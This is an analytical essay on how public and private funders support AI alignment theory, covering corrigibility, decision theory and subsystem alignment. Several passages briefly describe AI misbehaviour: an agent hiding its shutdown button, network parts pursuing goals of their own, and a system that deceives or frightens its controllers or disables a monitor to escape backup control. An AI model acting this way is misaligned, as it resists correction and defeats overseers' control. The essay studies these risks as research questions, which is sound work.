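Researchers can spend years on a vague question without noticing that they disagree about what it means. Requiring them to write down by month 3 what would count as an answer exposes such disagreements early. Soares and colleagues set out criteria of this kind for corrigibility by listing five conditions for a shutdown button, so anyone with a proposed design could check which conditions it failed. A good target can also outlast the programme that set it. In 2010 ARPA-E asked for batteries with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which later became the industry's usual benchmark.

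Milestones also let a funder move money away from failing projects. Ten three-year projects at £100,000 a year each cost £3 million. If the funder ends four of them after the first year, it saves £800,000, enough to pay for two new three-year projects and two years of another. This helps only if the four were truly failing, but a funder that never ends projects early also loses money on the ones that fail. Dated milestones might have shown sooner that MIRI's engineering-heavy programme was in trouble.

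Public funders have a further reason to set milestones, because they spend the money of taxpayers who didn't choose the project. ARPA-E's directors must by law recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). Few officials or taxpayers can judge research on agent foundations, and even Open Philanthropy's grantmakers found it hard to assess the quality of MIRI's work. A computer-checked proof gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on a researcher's reputation.

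Such evidence also helps researchers who lack the personal contacts behind some of Manifund's grants. For example, an unknown mathematician who proves a promised theorem on time can point to that when asking for more money.

Accountability also has drawbacks. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that pressure to show results within a political cycle pushes funders towards short-term work. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that officials may prefer a steady run of modest successes to many failures and one extraordinary result.

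### Problems that have no definition yet

The main objection to milestones in agency theory is that finding the right definition is often the result itself. Logical uncertainty is an example. In 2014, a funder could reasonably have asked for something impossible, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of arithmetic, gives every theorem probability 1, and obeys the laws of probability. No such algorithm exists, because it could be used to compute a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

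A team could have reported the impossibility, and a sensible funder would have accepted it as a useful result. But progress came when Garrabrant and colleagues instead required that no efficient trading strategy be able to exploit the probabilities. They still had to construct an algorithm that met this requirement, but nobody could have promised the requirement as a deliverable in advance, because formulating it was a large part of the discovery.

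ARIA let teams change the problem they were working on after talking to the Programme Director, which helps once a team knows that its question is wrong. It helps less during the months when the researchers suspect something is wrong but can't yet say what. At that stage, a project that is about to succeed and one that never will may look the same in a quarterly report.

Milestones can still be useful if they describe the search rather than its outcome. A team studying corrigibility might promise three candidate definitions of "successor" by month 6, each tested on ten difficult cases, with reasons for rejecting the ones that failed. This is close to the comparison of approaches that ARIA required in proposals. Anyone can check that the team did the work, and the team can meet the milestone even if all three definitions are bad. However, a team under pressure might choose ten easy cases,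 which is a milder form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem.

### What AI provers change

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

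AI provers have made precisely stated problems much easier to solve, which lowers the value of some milestones more than others. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so mathematicians had known for 167 years what a proof would have to show. But nobody can ask an AI system to prove that a design is corrigible until someone has defined "corrigible". When ARIA wrote its theory call in 2024, proving three properties of a new construction could be a reasonable year's work. An AI system might now do such proofs much faster, and most of the remaining work would be finding the construction and choosing the properties.

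When proofs are easy to produce, a badly worded milestone also becomes easier to meet without achieving anything. Suppose a team promises to prove that every agent meeting its definition of corrigibility shuts down when asked. If no agent can meet the definition, the theorem is true and Lean will accept the proof. A careful funder would also ask for an example of an agent that meets the definition and can do something useful.

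Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job, with strong rewards, and the rest into another, with weaker ones. A funder of theory could divide its money the same way. It could pay for proofs one at a time, perhaps with a prize for each precisely stated problem, and pay salaries to the people who look for definitions. Until recently, the same few mathematicians had to look for the definitions and prove the theorems.

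AI provers could also make exploration less risky for the researcher. Suppose the theorist who was choosing between lemmas and a reformulation can now test a new idea in three months instead of a year. If each idea has an independent 30% chance of working, four attempts give a 76% chance that at least one works within the first year. An annual review would then discourage exploration much less. Provers would provide the prompt feedback that exploration needs in Manso's model, but only on those consequences of a definition that they can derive. Researchers would still have to judge whether the definition captures what people mean by "agent" or "goal".

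So far, AI has done best in safety research where success can be measured with a clear test. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported on AI agents that each worked on a single failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in small models. The agents proposed training methods, ran them and improved them against safety benchmarks. The researchers chose these tasks partly because they could use benchmarks to judge whether a fix worked, instead of relying on fallible human judgment.

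Judging which questions are worth asking is harder, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE*. To test AI models on pairs of safety research proposals, they had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them, four to each proposal. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about, but did not rise overall.

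Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models did not clearly beat chance.

The test has limits as evidence about theory. All the proposals were for experiments, and the researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety and about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion. People who spent a day on a mathematical proposal might agree more often, or less often. Still, the low initial agreement is a warning for any funder that sorts hundreds of short applications quickly, as AISI did in 2025.

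In the parts of alignment theory that lack agreed definitions, the ability to formulate problems is probably now scarcer than the ability to solve them. But an AI model wrote all 135 proposals in the TASTE study, so the shortage may be of people who can tell which formulations are good. Open calls and milestones are poor ways to find these people, because both require someone to judge a formulation before others have tried to use it. A funder could look back after several years at whose definitions other researchers had adopted, and give those people long, flexible awards. This would follow Manso's advice to reward late success, but would do little for newcomers unless the funder also paid for some early attempts that it expected to fail. Resolution expects AI to do much of the mathematics and people to choose what to prove, so it has to find people with this judgement before anyone knows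 which definitions will last.

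## Which problems of agency are funded and which are left out

Public money directly funds work on three of the ten problems in the table below: reasoning without a single probability distribution, deciding what a model of the world can leave out, and predicting how several agents behave together. AISI has published questions about most of the others, but no known public award is mainly about any of them. Philanthropy covers more of the ten problems, often through general support for a person or group.

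The table counts awards, so a question in a research agenda earns no credit. The entries follow these rules:

- **Directly:** The award's description, or a paper it supported, makes the problem a main subject.
- **In part:** The award covers a piece of the problem or a simpler version, or gives general support to people who work on it.
- **No award found:** No known award meets either test.

A question mark means the case is doubtful. ARIA's column covers all 22 theory projects, but the Alignment Project's covers only 11 of its 60 awards. That is too few to rule out awards on a small topic such as corrigibility, so "no award found" doesn't prove that a funder excluded the problem.

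Private grants are harder to trace. The last column includes the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents can cooperate, and a small fund that announced its recipients in *Corrigibility research fund grantees round 1*. It also includes the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in Prague, which studies systems made up of many people and AI agents. For 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists general support for ACS of $231,500 and $12,000.

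| Problem | ARIA's theory strand | Alignment Project | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty beyond a single probability distribution | Directly: Kosoy | No award found | Directly: Kosoy's group, CORAL |
| Abstraction | Directly: Rosas | No award found | No award found |
| Multi-agent theory | In part: Kosoy | Directly: Jin | Directly: Manifund project on acausal interactions. In part: Cooperative AI Foundation; ACS |
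| Decision theory for embedded agents | In part?: Kosoy | In part?: Bergemann and Morris | In part: CORAL; Resolution |
| Logical uncertainty | No award found | No award found | In part: CORAL; Resolution |
| Robust delegation | No award found | In part: Bergemann and Morris | Directly: Demski |
| Corrigibility as a formal property | No award found | In part?: Kong | In part?: corrigibility research fund |
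| Subsystem alignment | No award found | In part: Van Roy | In part: Resolution |
| Ontology identification | In part?: Rosas | In part?: Kahn | In part?: CORAL |
| Theory of goal-directedness | No award found | No award found | In part?: CORAL |

### Where agency theory meets an engineering need

ARIA needed to cover uncertainty that a single probability distribution can't describe, because its definition of correctness requires a limit on harm in every model in a set. In its call, ARIA welcomed work on convex sets of "subprobability measures", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. For example, if a program answers "safe" with probability 0.7 and "unsafe" with probability 0.2, the missing 0.1 is the probability that it never finishes. A set of such measures can describe chance, ignorance and unfinished processes together.

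But an engineer who is unsure how often a valve sticks has an easier problem than an agent that is unsure about a world it is part of, because the engineer's choice of model doesn't change the valve. Kosoy's was the only ARIA theory project mainly about how an agent should learn in such a world, and ARIA lists it as closed. Kosoy's separate opportunity seed still provides some public money for work in this area.

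Abstraction is also useful to both engineers and agent theorists, because both need small models that remain true. ARIA wanted its language to express three relations between models: one model simulates another exactly, one allows everything the other can do and perhaps more, or one's behaviour stays within a fixed distance of the other's. Rosas's published results concern exact equivalence. The title of Filippo Bonchi's project, "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", suggests work on distances.

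ARIA's list of systems that the language should represent includes several kinds of game, such as the mean-field game, in which each member of a very large crowd responds to the crowd's average behaviour. The language therefore has to describe agents with aims of their own, but it doesn't have to include a theory of how an agent should reason and choose, which is what MIRI wanted.

UK AISI came closer to MIRI's version in its economics questions, where it asked for work on "open-source game theory", in which agents can read some or all of one another's code. For example, two programs might play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each program could search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one.

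Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would show each program that the other will cooperate, so both would cooperate and P would be true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof. If the programs search long enough, they find this proof and cooperate. In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem leads a program to take the smaller banknote.

AISI also asked which definition of equilibrium suits agents that can commit themselves in this way. Standard game theory often rules out a plan if the agent would later want to abandon it, but an agent whose code is visible may be able to prove that it will stick to the plan. Zhijing Jin's award, for guarantees about groups of AI agents, is the closest match among the 11 awards, though it may not involve agents that reason about one another's code.

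UK AISI posed a related question about learning in a large population of agents that play a game repeatedly, with new opponents each round. It asked whether infra-Bayesian learners, the kind Kosoy studies, can reach a state in which none could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, and if not, how much they lose in the worst case. A good answer would link two of the funded topics in the table.

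Private funders support work on more unusual multi-agent questions. For example, Manifund's regrantors gave $80,000 to a project on acausal interactions. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford for work in 2024 and 2025. They planned to build interpretable models of cooperation and competition, and to ask participants to judge scenarios in which agents help or hinder one another.

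Another of the foundation's projects studies how an AI system should act for several people who want different things. One method, Nash welfare, multiplies everyone's scores. If plan A is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Bob, its product is 9. If plan B is worth 4 to each, its product is 16, so B ranks higher even though A has the higher total. Doubling all of Ann's scores doubles both products and leaves the order unchanged, so nobody has to decide whether a point for Ann is worth the same as a point for Bob. The method helps with conflicts between people's preferences, but those preferences must already be known.

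### Problems with questions but few awards

**Decision theory.** UK AISI wrote that existing theories assume unlimited computation, perfectly observed rewards or a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. It argued that none of these assumptions holds for the most advanced AI systems, and asked for a theory that a real computer could use. Demski and Garrabrant made essentially the same complaint in 2019. AISI listed this problem among new questions on which it knew of no earlier work, but cited their paper a few lines later.

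Bergemann and Morris's award may touch the problem through its work on memory. A standard puzzle shows how. A driver has to pass two identical junctions and can't remember whether the first is already behind. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver goes straight on with probability p at each junction, the expected value is

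4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best plan is to go straight two-thirds of the time, which gives an average payoff of about 1.33. A driver following this plan who reaches a junction should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If the driver then recalculates while treating this 60% as fixed, going straight one-third of the time appears best. Doing that at both junctions gives an average payoff of only 1.

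It is a mistake to treat a choice as if it affected only the present junction, because the same decision rule runs at both junctions. An AI system that forgets earlier tests, or runs as many copies, faces a similar problem. The entry is doubtful because economists can study how designers should use forgetting without settling how the forgetful agent should reason.

Kosoy's project is doubtful for a different reason. Infra-Bayesianism includes a rule for choosing actions when the world may respond to the agent, but the recent papers mostly study how fast such an agent learns. In the request to Manifund's donors, Kosoy listed better-founded counterfactuals as an aim of the group's wider work. Resolution's agent foundations team, which includes Demski and Garrabrant, has the clearest private backing.

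**Logical uncertainty.** UK AISI asked which frameworks beyond "Heyting algebra valuations" could support reasoning by someone who doesn't know all the consequences of their beliefs. A Heyting algebra allows truth values between true and false, so a statement and its negation can both fall short of true. But every provable statement still gets the highest value, including a true statement about a digit of π that nobody has computed, so the extra values can't represent uncertainty about that digit.

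AISI's suggested related reading includes a 2024 paper co-written by Sam Staton, who leads an ARIA theory project. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* describes that project as a study of statistical models and how they combine. The project's mathematics is close to that used for logical uncertainty, but it concerns a different kind of uncertainty, so it doesn't count as an award for logical uncertainty.

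Private funding exists here too. Kosoy listed logical uncertainty among the things that CORAL's theory of "metacognitive agents" might explain, and Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, has moved to Resolution, which is well funded. However, neither CORAL nor Resolution is guaranteed to spend its money on this problem.

**Robust delegation.** Economists have long studied how to delegate to someone with different aims and better information, so Bergemann and Morris's project covers part of this problem. The Löbian obstacle is a separate difficulty because it arises even when a successor has the same aims as its predecessor.

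UK AISI wanted proofs that still hold after "learning, self-improvement, or interaction with other agents". No public award is known to fund work on such proofs for a self-improving agent. Demski's privately funded *Understanding Trust* project studies when an agent can trust a successor or a changed version of itself.

On **corrigibility**, UK AISI's closest question was how myopia affects the trade-off between an agent's safety and its usefulness. A myopic agent cares little or not at all about later rewards. Suppose an agent would lose 3 points today by hiding its shutdown button, but gain 10 tomorrow. If it values each of tomorrow's points at 0.2, the gain is worth only 2 points, so it leaves the button alone. But it would also skip maintenance that had the same loss and gain.

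Even a good answer would mainly address the incentive to resist shutdown, one of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set. Linglong Kong's award funds work on whether further training can correct a system after release. Brooks describes its subject as "resistant behaviors", so the work clearly bears on correction, but it uses statistical methods and does not aim to define corrigibility.

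The corrigibility research fund supports people who work explicitly on corrigibility. One recipient was writing a graduate thesis on it and had been discussing CAST, an approach in which corrigibility is an AI's only goal. Another founded a robotics company and is moving into alignment. According to *Corrigibility research fund grantees round 1*, at least some of the work is on whether traits such as obedience and transparency emerge. That sounds experimental, so the money may do little to advance the formal problem.

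**Subsystem alignment** concerns the risk that parts of a neural network begin to pursue goals of their own. UK AISI cited examples of this in restricted settings, and asked whether a rule from Kosoy's theory could detect when two parts of a network model each other as agents with private aims. It also wanted a way to suppress this behaviour, with a proof that the method works. Ben Van Roy's model of how training produces dangerous systems could help explain when such goals arise. Resolution's researchers study related questions about how networks learn.

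Rosas's work helps show why **ontology identification** is difficult. A model with two states is enough to predict what the robot in the ring of 1,000 red and blue rooms will see. The goal of reaching a red room can still be expressed after switching from 1,000 states to two, but the goal of reaching room 17 cannot, because nothing in the smaller model corresponds to that room.

UK AISI proposed testing this kind of failure with an "ontology-mixing attack", which trains an AI system with one way of dividing up the world and then gives it a more compressed one. None of the 11 known awards is mainly about this problem. Yonatan Kahn's physics data could reveal whether a network has learned the quantities people care about, which is a useful first step. Kosoy's work on rewards for things an agent never directly observes is also relevant, but it is unclear whether the group's general funding supports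 it.

No known public award funds work on **goal-directedness**. AISI asked when training produces objectives inside a network, but answering that requires a way to recognise an objective. Kosoy's candidate alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, also requires the system to work out which things in the world are agents and what they want. Kosoy's group, CORAL, therefore has a reason to study goal-directedness, and private donors have supported the group.

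### Why the public awards leave gaps

ARIA's written scope explains some of the omissions. The agency warned that it was unlikely to fund approaches with "substantial conceptual friction with a probabilistic approach or with a causal approach". Logical uncertainty fits poorly with ordinary probability theory, which requires an agent to know every consequence of its beliefs. Some theories of embedded choice fit poorly with causal models, because under these theories an agent must consider what its decision implies about copies of itself that it can't affect. Kosoy's project fitted the scope more easily because it extends probability theory instead of replacing it.

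The Alignment Project had no such exclusion. Guidance from the AI Security Institute (AISI) invited projects outside the listed problems, and AISI's own questions covered embedded agents and logical uncertainty. But *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many questions concern scalable oversight and debate. AISI also chose areas that it thought the safety community underrated, according to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. Agent foundations developed within that community, so a fund looking for neglected disciplines might look elsewhere.

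A second cause is that ARIA's safety design didn't require solutions to some of these problems. Corrigibility is the clearest example. In the 2024 call, ARIA described "backup controllers" that could take over from an advanced AI system before it reached a dangerous state. Suppose an AI system controls the flow into a tank. The water can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute, the backup needs five minutes to close the inlet, and a monitor checks the level once a minute. The backup must take over whenever the water is within 12 centimetres of the top, because the water could rise 2 centimetres between checks and another 10 while the inlet closes.

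This correction works even if the AI system doesn't accept it, as long as the system can't disable the monitor or the backup. A theory of corrigibility matters much more if the system can persuade, deceive or frighten the people who control the switch. ARIA later cancelled the competition for the machine-learning side of the programme, but the plan explains why the programme's theorists didn't need to define a corrigible agent.

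Eligibility is a weaker explanation. ARIA accepted individuals, and two independent researchers lead theory projects. The AI Security Institute required a host organisation, but its guidance on how it sets funding mentions "independent researcher" as a possible status. It promised to pair such researchers with a host, but the promise came late and some may already have decided not to apply.

Kosoy's case shows how private money can solve this problem before a public call opens. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) hosted the ARIA project. A year earlier, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had listed $339,900 in general support for ALTER. That money helped sustain an organisation that could receive a grant for Kosoy's theorems, although it was not itself given for them.

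AISI's preference for applicants with a track record may also have kept newcomers out. By contrast, one of the corrigibility fund's recipients had no substantial public work on the subject, and the fund relied on what he had shared privately.

A four-month grant is a much more serious obstacle to important results than a two-year one. ARIA asked applicants to finish by September 2025, little more than a year after it planned to sign the agreements, but Staton's project was scheduled to run from October 2024 to September 2026. The Alignment Project recommended up to 24 months, though AISI preferred 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly. MIRI published its agenda in December 2014, and *Logical Induction* followed in 2016. This suggests that two years can be enough for an important result, although MIRI's researchers had already spent time on the subject.

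The AI Security Institute's demand for actionable outputs probably discouraged foundational proposals. When an applicant asked which criteria usually decided the shortlist, the institute answered that proposals with clear relevance, feasibility and practical impact were the most likely to succeed. Its guidance also told applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators. These criteria are easier to meet with a rare-event method, which could produce a tool for estimating failures, than with a new definition of a goal, which has no obvious user until other theorists have built on it.

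The last possible cause is that few people applied. The AI Security Institute announced more than 800 applications but gave no breakdown by topic. If ten of them concerned decision theory, corrigibility or goal-directedness, and reviewers treated those ten like any other proposal, the fund's overall success rate of about 7.5% would imply a 46% chance that none was funded. The lack of awards therefore isn't enough to tell whether reviewers were hostile to these topics or few people applied.

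The evidence is strongest for scope and safety design at ARIA, because both appear in the call and match the projects ARIA chose. At AISI, the actionability rule is a plausible reason for the gaps, but nobody can tell how much difference it made without knowing who applied.

### Whether the omissions matter

One view is that public funders were right to choose problems on which researchers could make progress. ARIA wanted applicants to show that time spent on a problem was likely to produce progress, which would be hard to show for many questions about agency. Andrea Lincoln, an adviser to the Alignment Project, supports a related preference for proof. In a statement published by the UK AI Security Institute, she called approaches that seek guarantees "fundamentally appropriate to circumstances where your solution must be robust to optimization pressure".

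Lincoln's standard favours problems that have already been stated precisely, though she wasn't arguing against agent foundations, whose researchers want guarantees too. A funder can pay for a proof about water tanks this year, whereas a team looking for a definition of agency may finish with three candidates and no way to choose among them. Waiting for a definition also does harm if developers need better protection now.

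The opposite view is that public funders have neglected questions that safety depends on. Kosoy wants a theory of agents because she thinks it is needed to analyse threats and prove that alignment methods work. UK AISI itself made a strong version of this argument, warning that without solid foundations, developers would have only "ad-hoc patches" that stop working when an AI system changes how it makes decisions.

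Another adviser, Zico Kolter, wrote that the goals of alignment may be simple to state but need "large amounts of research to be done to make these objectives concrete". This supports paying people to formulate problems, though Kolter didn't single out the problems on MIRI's list.

Whether a funding gap matters depends partly on how people plan to keep AI systems safe. A formally verified firewall can block a forbidden message without a theory of why an AI system sent it, so ARIA's choice makes sense for the systems it now hopes to protect. The same approach helps less with a system that advises ministers or runs a company, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

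The gap is harder to defend at the AI Security Institute (AISI). One of its two stated main questions was how to design AI systems that "do not attempt" dangerous actions. To answer that in general, researchers need some account of what it means for a system to attempt something. A proof that a system will never attempt an action has to define what counts as an attempt. Researchers can study clear examples experimentally without such a definition, just as biologists can study animals without an agreed definition of life.

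On a third reading, public money already funds the old questions under new names. AISI organised its agenda by academic discipline, so an economist could work on one of MIRI's problems without having heard of MIRI. The table lists four of AISI's versions of these problems and what each leaves open.

| MIRI's problem | AISI's version | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory for embedded agents | Which equilibrium suits agents that can make credible commitments? | How one agent should reason about actions it never takes |
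| Robust delegation | How can people use an AI system whose possible actions they don't know? | How an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does |
| Subsystem alignment | When does training create an unintended objective? | What counts as an objective inside a network |
| Ontology identification | When can an agent learn the value of things it can't observe? | What to do when people and the agent divide the world into different states |

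The new versions have advantages. Economists and learning theorists bring tested methods, and a partial result in an established field can earn a researcher a university post. Outsiders may also notice a solution that a small community has missed. But researchers also bring the usual assumptions of their disciplines. Economists generally start with agents that have known kinds of preference, and learning theorists start with a list of hypotheses. In agent foundations, the problem is often where the preferences come from and what the list should contain.

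This reading describes AISI's questions well, but the known awards support it only in part. The support is strongest where a discipline already had suitable tools, as game theory did for groups of agents. Goal-directedness has no discipline with such tools, and corrigibility gets only indirect attention, through myopia and further training.

On the application form, UK AISI asked applicants to choose the priority area that best fitted their proposal. A mathematician trying to define what a goal is would probably have chosen learning theory, because AISI listed agent foundations there, together with inner alignment, under the last of eight headings.
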